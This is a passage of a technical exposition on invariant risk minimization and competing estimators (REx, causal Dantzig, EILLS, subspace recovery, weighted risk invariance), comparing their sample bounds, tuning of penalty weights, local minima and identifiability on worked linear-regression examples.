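|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²)·log(2h/δ) | the larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4h/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ) |
| Effects or hidden common causes | the same, but ERM approaches the wrong weights | (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2h/δ) |

Under covariate shift, the mean of Y given all the inputs is the same in every environment, so IRM and ERM approach the same predictor. With many candidates, the first term of the IRM bound dominates and exceeds the ERM bound by only (8L²/ν²)·log 2, so neither method has a clear advantage.

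The second row applies to the linear model of Arjovsky's recovery theorem. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that IRM's weights lie within a distance of order √ε of the causal weights. Since the required sample grows as 1/ε², halving this distance takes 16 times as much data under this bound. With 2d environments for d inputs, the sample size grows as d² for a fixed number of candidates, and approximately as d³ if all weights within a bounded range are allowed. These sample sizes are sufficient, but smaller ones may also be enough.

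The assumptions exclude two of the problems above. The environments must lie in linear general position, which gives b a first-order effect on the penalty. In Arjovsky's example, where the environments don't meet this condition, a penalty limit of ε allows a b of order ε^(1/4), much larger than √ε for small ε. The candidates must also have a minimum size, which rules out the zero predictor. The formal statement that IRM returns an exact multiple of the causal weights is too strong, because any positive ε also admits weights that are close to causal but include a little of the effects.

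### The regression experiments

Ahuja and colleagues tested the four kinds of shift that Hofland later used, the last of which combines a hidden common cause with effects of Y. Each regression had ten inputs and two environments, with noise standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. The table gives the squared distance between the estimated and causal weights, averaged over 25 trials:

| Shift | Method | 50 samples | 500 samples | 2,000 samples |
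|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | ERM | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.018 |
| | IRM | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| Hidden common cause | ERM | 1.48 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | IRM | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Effects | ERM | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| | IRM | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Both | ERM | 1.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| | IRM | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Under covariate shift, ERM has about half of IRM's error at 2,000 samples, a gap much larger than the standard errors. With a hidden common cause, IRM's advantage disappears by 500 samples, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to ERM's very small bias in that setup. When the inputs include effects of the target, ERM's error levels off near 0.8 and IRM's is lower at every sample size.

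IRM's error also levels off, even though its exact solution in the setup with effects is causal. More data would probably not remove this error, because the penalty weights in the search ran only from 0 to 0.1. If these values play the role of λ here, they are small, since λ = 0.1 in Arjovsky's example leaves the regression weights almost exactly where ERM puts them.

IRM's advantage at 50 samples is harder to interpret because ERM used a standard least-squares routine, while IRM took 50,000 gradient steps. Some of the difference may come from how the search ended rather than from the penalty.

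In the same paper's experiments on the coloured-digit task, IRM helped only when there was enough data. With 5,000 images, IRM and ERM both had test errors of about 75 per cent. IRM's error fell to 60 per cent with 10,000 images and 33 per cent with 60,000, while ERM's stayed above 69 per cent. In the covariate-shift version, the errors with 60,000 images were 8.2 per cent for ERM and 9.6 per cent for IRM.

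*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) shows that, for binary classifiers trained by ERM on pooled data, the data needed per environment falls in inverse proportion to the number of environments, down to a fixed minimum. The bound compares these classifiers with the best classifier for each environment. That classifier may itself rely on effects of the label, so the bound does not address recovery of the causal weights.

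### Choosing λ without the test environment

The usual way to choose a tuning parameter is to hold back some of the training data and take the value with the lowest error on that held-out part. This favours a small penalty, as noted for the unit tests of Aubin and colleagues. In Arjovsky's example, the total held-out risk would rise from 1.875 at λ = 0 towards 30 as the weights approached the causal ones, so with enough data this method always selects the smallest λ available.

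Ahuja and colleagues used the same rule in both sets of experiments, but for the images they allowed only penalty weights between 10,000 and 100,000. They could therefore use the validation data only to choose among strong penalties. They had already decided to penalise strongly because they knew that the colour was misleading.

Another option is to hold back a whole training environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with e = 5 in their simulations. Whether this works depends on what changes in that environment. Consider a version with one cause and one effect, where ERM trains on e = 0.2 and e = 2:

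| Noise that changes with e | ERM weights | ERM's risk at e = 5 | Causal risk at e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect noise | (0.67, 0.33) | 3.2 | 1 |
| Target noise | (0.33, 0.67) | 3.2 | 25 |

When the effect noise changes, a model that relies on the effect predicts worse in the held-out environment, so validation selects a large λ. When the target noise changes, the effect predicts the target even better in the held-out environment than in training, so validation selects λ = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues report accurate weights in both kinds of setup, perhaps because all the values of λ they tried were large enough.

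An analyst could also tune λ on a related task. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* chose the penalty weight and its starting time on one simulated control task and kept them for two others. This avoids using the test environments, but it assumes that the tasks have similar scales and changes between environments. Ahuja and colleagues instead set a limit ε on the penalty in their theory, which means choosing ε rather than λ. But the sampling error of the derivatives gives a rough lower bound for ε, since a stricter limit may reject the causal weights.

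### Starting points and the zero predictor

Even with the right λ, the search can stop at the wrong place, because the IRMv1 objective is not convex. Arjovsky's example has several local minima when λ is large. Steepest descent with very small steps and unlimited data ends at these weights:

| Starting weights | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (0.92, 0.23) | (0.15, −0.07) |
| (0, 0.1) | (−0.29, 0.16) | (−0.11, 0.06) |
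| ERM: (0.06, 0.94) | (0.92, 0.23) | (0.98, 0.12) |

The failed searches all end with an objective between 59 and 60, close to the 60 obtained by predicting zero everywhere. That predictor has no penalty, so a large λ keeps small weights near zero. With λ = 10,000, even a search that starts with weight only on the cause stays near zero.

Starting from the ERM weights works here because the minimum moves continuously from ERM's solution towards the causal one as λ grows. It can fail in other models, where a feasible but non-causal predictor may lie close to the ERM weights.

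A large λ also slows the search. At the minimum with b = 0.1, the objective curves about 65,000 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Plain gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it needs tens of thousands of steps to progress along the flat one. If the search approaches the minimum from the direction of the ERM solution and stops early, it will leave too much weight on the effect.

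### When to apply the penalty

Because of these problems, many experiments begin with little or no penalty and raise it later. In their image experiments, Ahuja and colleagues followed the original IRM work and imposed the large penalty only after 190 training steps. Krueger and colleagues varied the starting time in the coloured-digit task and found it critical for both IRM and REx. The best results came from a sudden increase after about 100 passes through the data. A gradual exponential increase did significantly worse, though still better than guessing.

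Their explanation has two parts. If the penalty is applied before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction. If it is applied after the network has memorised the training data, the errors are close to zero in every environment and the penalties give almost no signal. In a linear regression, the constant prediction corresponds to the zero predictor. Memorisation is possible only if there are at least as many inputs as data points. The regression can then usually fit every point exactly, which makes both penalties zero however much weight it puts on the effects.

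Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen, which requires no test data. They call their evidence observational because they formed the hypothesis by looking at runs on the same task, and they left testing it on another task to future work. In linear regression with more data points than inputs, this gap may never widen, and gradually raising λ from the ERM solution is a more natural schedule.

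Few of the 340 random settings they searched succeeded. In three harder versions of the digit task, where the input distribution also changed, V-REx beat guessing in 4.4, 23.7 and 2.0 per cent of trials when that change was strong, and IRM never did. These percentages do not carry over to linear regression, because the trials used neural networks, whose training can fail in more ways.

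## Other estimators for the same linear problem

IRM and REx can return the wrong weights either because their penalties don't use all the relevant information in the data, or because the data don't contain enough information to determine the causal weights. Applying other estimators to the same environments helps to distinguish these explanations. As before, the results assume unlimited data and penalty weights unless stated otherwise.

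### The causal Dantzig

REx requires equal risks across environments. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, require equal gradients instead. For two environments their condition is

E_1[X_j(Y − v·X)] = E_2[X_j(Y − v·X)] for every input X_j.

Each side is −½ times the derivative of that environment's risk with respect to the weight v_j. The gradients have to agree, but they need not be zero. The condition is linear in v, so with S_e = E_e[XXᵀ] it becomes

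(S_1 − S_2)·v = E_1[XY] − E_2[XY].

If S_1 − S_2 is invertible, there is exactly one solution. Its formula is the least-squares formula with averages replaced by differences between environments, and it involves no penalty weight, starting point or local minima.

In the earlier model with a hidden variable H, Var(N1) is 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. E[X1²] is therefore 2 in the first and 4 in the second, and E[X1·Y] is 3 in the first and 5 in the second. The estimate is (3 − 5)/(2 − 4) = 1, which is the causal weight. H adds 1 to E[X1·Y] in both environments, so the subtraction removes its contribution.

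The method recovers the causal weights if the covariance of each input with the target noise is the same in both environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for additive interventions, which add a shift or extra noise to the equations of the inputs. The added part must be uncorrelated with the existing noise, and the coefficients and the equation for Y must stay the same. There may be hidden common causes, and variables may influence each other in a cycle.

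Measurement error in the inputs also cancels if its distribution is the same in every environment. Suppose Y = 2·X1 + NY, where X1 has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, and is measured with error of variance 1 in both. The least-squares slopes are 1 and 1.5, but the causal Dantzig gives (2 − 6)/(2 − 4) = 2. Measurement error in Y can differ between environments because it does not affect the inputs. The causal weights therefore satisfy the causal Dantzig's condition, but not REx's, in the earlier example of hospitals with instruments of different precision.

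The estimator's main drawback is sampling error. *Generalised Causal Dantzig* (2024) notes that it has a large variance when the environments differ only slightly or moderately, and often predicts much worse than least squares on new data. In the example with H, with Gaussian noise and σY² = 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.02 with 10,000 data points per environment. If Var(N1) rises only from 1 to 1.1, the standard deviation is about 0.3, not far below the least-squares bias of 0.49. With the same small rise and 1,000 points per environment, the estimator's denominator is smaller than its sampling error.

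With more than two environments, an analyst can pool them into two groups or minimise the largest discrepancy between any environment and the average of the others. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend pooling when the groups are homogeneous, because it lowers the variance, but pooling can also average away several strong interventions.

### Environment-invariant linear least squares

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, keep the assumption behind IRM, that the mean of Y given its causes is the same linear function everywhere, but use a stricter penalty. Their estimator, EILLS, minimises

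Σ_e R_e(v) + γ·Σ_j 1{v_j ≠ 0}·Σ_e (E_e[X_j(Y − v·X)])².

The indicator 1{v_j ≠ 0} equals 1 if the predictor uses input X_j and 0 otherwise. The penalty is therefore zero only if, in every environment, the prediction error is uncorrelated with every input the predictor uses. This means that least squares on those inputs must give the same weights in every environment.

IRMv1's condition is weaker because it adds up the same terms before comparing them with zero:

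Σ_j v_j·E_e[X_j(Y − v·X)] = 0.

Positive and negative terms in IRMv1's sum can cancel. In the earlier example with σ1² = 4 and changing target noise, IRM returned (−0.5, 1). That predictor's error has covariance 2 with X1 and 1 with X2, so the sum is −0.5·2 + 1·1 = 0. EILLS squares each covariance before adding them and gets 2² + 1² = 5 in each environment.

The indicator also means that EILLS can recover the causal weights exactly with a finite penalty, because any nonzero weight on X2 adds the whole term for X2. In Arjovsky's opening example, this term is 10² + 20² = 500 near the causal weights. Minimising the objective over each set of inputs shows that EILLS returns exactly (1, 0) once γ exceeds about 158, whereas IRMv1 with λ = 15,000 still leaves a weight of 0.1 on X2.

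Fan and colleagues prove that the causal weights are the unique minimum for a large enough γ if, for any set of inputs with at least one correlated with the target noise in the pooled data, the least-squares weights on that set differ between at least two environments. The risk term rules out other predictors that use only inputs uncorrelated with the noise in the pooled data, because they cannot have a lower total risk than the causal weights.

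Two environments can satisfy this condition for every set at once, however many inputs there are. Fan and colleagues contrast this with the IRM paper's theory, which they say needs at least as many environments as inputs. They also bound the error of the estimated weights in finite samples. A version that adds a penalty for each selected input finds the right set even when there are more inputs than data points.

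However, the minimum can be hard to compute. For a fixed set of inputs, it can be found by solving a system of linear equations, but there are 2^d possible sets. Given the NP-hardness result described earlier, a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist.

### The earlier examples again

The table shows the results of both estimators on examples with known IRM and REx solutions. Each example has two environments. The causal weights are (1, 0, 0) with two effects, 1 with H, and (1, 0) otherwise. "Undetermined" means that S_1 − S_2 is singular.

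| What differs | IRM | REx | Causal Dantzig | EILLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2²: 1 and 9 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | b = 0, a undetermined | (1, 0) |
| σ1² and σY²: both 10, then both 20 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| σY²: 1 and 9, with σ1² = 4 | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | b = 1, a undetermined | (1, 0) |
| σ1²: 1 and 9 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | any a + b = 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| σ1²: 1 and 9; σ2²: 1 and 2 | (0.43, 0.53) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
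| σ1²: 1 and 2; σ2²: 2 and 1 | (0.81, 0.25) | (1, 0.25) or (0.5, 0.25) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| k: 1 and 2, with σY² = 2 | (1.048, 0.100) or (−0.704, 0.490) | (0.34, 0.59) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two effects, (k2, k3): (1, 2) and (2, 1) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) | undetermined | (1, 0, 0) |
| Hidden H; variance of N1: 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden H; variance of H: 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

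When σ1² rises and σ2² falls, two lines of predictors satisfy REx's condition. The causal Dantzig requires the difference between the risks to have zero gradient, which happens only at (1, 0). REx fails here because it compares only one number per environment, the risk.

The causal Dantzig has no risk term, so it cannot determine the weight on the cause when only the effect noise changes. It also assumes constant coefficients, so when k changes from 1 to 2, it gives the effect zero weight but triples the weight on the cause.

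In the example with two effects, IRM and REx accept the stable sum X2 + X3. EILLS treats the inputs separately and rejects both effects, because neither has a stable relation to Y on its own. EILLS has this advantage only if the analyst observes the effects separately. If a data set recorded X2 + X3 and X2 − X3 instead, EILLS would select the sum and return the same predictions as IRM and REx.

### Different causes, identical data

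Other failures in the table have nothing to do with the penalty. When only σ1² changes and the noise is Gaussian, a second causal model generates exactly the same data in every environment:

X1 = N1  
X2 = X1 + M2  
Y = ½·X1 + ½·X2 + MY

with Var(M2) = 2 and Var(MY) = ½. Here X2 is a cause of Y, and the causal weights are (1/2, 1/2). An estimator that uses only the data must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

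The disagreement over Arjovsky's example has a similar explanation. The original equations imply

X2 = X1 + NY + N2  
Y = X2 − N2.

If these were the structural equations, X2 would be a cause of Y, N2 would be a hidden common cause of both, and the change in NY would be an additive intervention on X2. The causal weights would then be (0, 1), which are the weights that REx and the causal Dantzig estimate. The two models produce identical data, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to judge whether a hidden common cause or a change in target noise is more plausible.

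The last row of the table works the same way. If Y = 2·X1 − N1 + NY, where N1 is the hidden common cause, the data are the same as before and the causal weight is 2.

Even when EILLS gives the correct answer, it relies on its condition. If the noise is Gaussian and only k changes, X1 could be another effect of Y whose relation to Y happens to be stable. The causal weights would then be (0, 0), but EILLS would still return (1, 0).

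### Missing outcomes

Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, study EILLS in environments where many data points have inputs but no recorded Y. The analyst has a prediction rule for each environment to fill in the missing values.

Treating those values as real data would hide errors in the prediction rule. If the rule were the least-squares fit from Arjovsky's first environment, every filled-in Y would equal 0.09·X1 + 0.91·X2 exactly, and the weight on the effect, X2, would look correct. Jia and Bradic instead construct an objective that corrects for the bias of the filled-in values. They bound the error of the weights in terms of the share of missing outcomes and the average error of the prediction rule. In simulations and an application to bike rentals, the method lowered prediction error even with a biased rule, as long as the bias was moderate.

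The extension keeps EILLS's assumption that the causes are uncorrelated with the target noise, so it does not help with hidden common causes.

### Recovering a subspace first

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, first find the directions in the input data that correspond to the causes, then run an ordinary regression on them. This method avoids IRM's non-convex search and allows the inputs to be mixtures of causes and spurious features.

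In this regression model, the causes Z_c have the same distribution in every environment and determine Y without noise. The d_s spurious features are linear functions of the causes, with coefficients and intercepts that change between environments. The average input in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e, where A and B describe the mixing, μ_c is the fixed mean of the causes and μ_e is the mean of the spurious features. These averages therefore differ only along the spurious directions, which are the columns of B. The differences span all d_s directions when d_s + 1 of the means μ_e are affinely independent, which requires at least 11 environments for ten spurious features.

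ERM on the pooled data also returns the causal weights in this model, so the theorem adds little to ERM for recovering them. The causal predictor has zero error, and any other predictor with zero error would need a weighted sum of the spurious features whose mean is the same in all d_s + 1 environments. The assumption on the means rules out such a sum.

Removing the directions in which the input averages move between environments can still help when the theorem's conditions do not hold. Let X2 = Y + m + N2, with m = 0 in one environment and m = 1 in the other, and all noise variances equal to 1. ERM with an intercept puts a weight of 0.44 on X2. The averages move only along X2, so removing that direction leaves X1, and the regression gives the weights (1, 0). If the mean of X1 shifts instead, the averages of both inputs move together. Removing that direction leaves only X1 − X2, and the regression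 gives (−0.5, 0.5). In the earlier examples every variable has mean zero in every environment, so there is no direction to remove.

### Unequal noise and regret

Methods that compare raw squared errors are sensitive to differences in noise. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, point out that the noisiest environment can have the largest squared error even if the predictor already fits it well. They therefore also consider regret, the risk minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the chosen class achieves there. If the class contains the true regression functions, the noise cancels and only the distance from each environment's best predictor remains.

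In Arjovsky's example, minimising the largest regret puts a weight of 0.934 on the effect, compared with 0.952 for group DRO. The result no longer depends on the noisier environment alone, but the predictor still relies on the effect. Freni and colleagues do not aim to recover the causal weights and assume no causal structure.

Replacing risks with regrets in REx would not solve its noise problem either. The regrets at the causal weights are unequal, at 9.1 and 19.0, so the causal predictor would still fail the test. Regret subtracts the noise that remains after using all inputs, including the effect, but REx would need to subtract the noise that remains after using only the causes.

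### Weighted risk invariance

*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) corrects for a different kind of noise difference, which the recovery theorems for REx exclude. Y is noisier at some values of its causes than at others. This pattern is the same in every environment, but the environments contain those values in different proportions.

For example, let the target noise have variance 1 when X1 is ±1 and variance 9 when X1 is ±3. If 80 per cent of the data in environment A and 20 per cent in environment B have X1 = ±1, the causal risks are 2.6 and 7.4, and REx rejects the causal weights. Wong and colleagues multiply each squared error by the density of its cause values in the other environment. Using the shares of the two groups as weights gives

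A: 0.8·0.2·1 + 0.2·0.8·9 = 1.6  
B: 0.2·0.8·1 + 0.8·0.2·9 = 1.6.

The weighted risks agree, so the causal weights satisfy the condition. If the noise variance in B were doubled at every value of X1, the weighted risk in B would be 3.2 and the causal weights would no longer satisfy the condition. Weighted risk invariance therefore does not help in Arjovsky's example, where the noise level changes between environments.

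Wong and colleagues also state a recovery theorem for linear regression with constant target noise. If the environments outnumber the effects and are in general position, a predictor that satisfies the condition puts no weight on the effects. They add that general position holds with probability 1 for one choice of weighting.

The required number of environments appears to be too low. In the earlier example with one effect and k = 1 and 2, X1 has the same distribution in both environments, so the risks under that weighting equal the plain risks. REx's non-causal solution, (0.5, 0.5), therefore satisfies the weighted condition too. Any other two values of k also leave non-causal solutions, and it takes a third value to remove them.

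The weights also depend on the distribution of the causes, which the analyst does not know in advance. Wong and colleagues alternate between fitting the predictor and estimating the densities, which is not guaranteed to converge. In a coloured-digit task where digit frequencies differed and the noise depended on the digit, their method reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, against 58.2 for V-REx and 61.3 for IRM. All methods used validation data from the test environment.

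### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

To make up for training environments that are too similar, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* replaces IRMv1's squared average derivative with the average squared derivative. For squared error this is

J_e(v) = E_e[(2Ŷ(Ŷ − Y))²].

Because J_e is linear in the data distribution, mixtures with negative coefficients work as they do in REx. Of the two versions, mm-IRMv1 penalises the worst mixture, and v-IRMv1 penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

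The linear experiment has five causes, one target and five effects. The standard deviation of the causes and of the effect noise is e, while the target noise always has variance 1. Each cell gives the mean squared error of the weights on the causes, then on the effects. The ERM row is not from the experiment but is the exact solution of the published equations:

| | e = 0.2 and 2 | e = 0.2 and 1 | e = 0.2 and 0.6 |
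|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0.487, 0.205 | 0.798, 0.464 | 1.418, 0.686 |
| v-IRMv1 | 0.414, 0.218 | 0.503, 0.360 | 1.151, 0.581 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 0.218, 0.131 | 0.222, 0.206 | 1.006, 0.564 |
| ERM, exact | 0.507, 0.020 | 0.820, 0.033 | 0.925, 0.037 |

The mm version improves on IRMv1 throughout, most clearly in the middle column. The differences in the first column are uncertain because the reported spread is larger than the errors. If the experiment followed the published equations, all three penalised methods put more weight on the effects than ERM would.

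In this model, IRM can miss the causal weights even when the environments are dissimilar. With unlimited data and e = 0.2 and 2, its solution puts about −0.04 on each cause and 0.2 on each effect. Its average risk is 0.42, compared with 1 for the causal weights. REx would recover the causal weights from any of the three pairs of environments, because only the target noise stays fixed across environments.

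The new penalty also fails to recover the causal weights as λ tends to infinity. At those weights J_e equals 20e², which is 0.8 for e = 0.2 and 80 for e = 2. J_e is zero only if the prediction or the error is zero at every data point, so a very large λ favours the zero predictor. Any improvement in the weights therefore requires a suitable finite λ.

### Requirements and costs

In the table, d is the number of inputs and d_s the number of spurious features.

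| Method | What may vary between environments | Hidden common causes | Environments needed for recovery | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Dantzig | shifts and added noise in the inputs; measurement error in Y | yes | two, if S_1 − S_2 is invertible | one system of d linear equations |
| EILLS | anything except the mean of Y given its causes | no | two can be enough, if the weights change for every set with an input correlated with the target noise | up to 2^d regressions |
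| Subspace recovery | means of the spurious features and their dependence on the causes | no | d_s + 1, in a model where ERM also succeeds | one eigen-decomposition and one regression |
| Weighted risk invariance | distribution of the causes; coefficients and noise of the effects | no | stated as more than the number of effects, but two are too few for one effect | repeated fitting of predictor and densities |
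| mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 | no recovery theorem | no recovery theorem | no recovery theorem | gradient descent on a non-convex objective |
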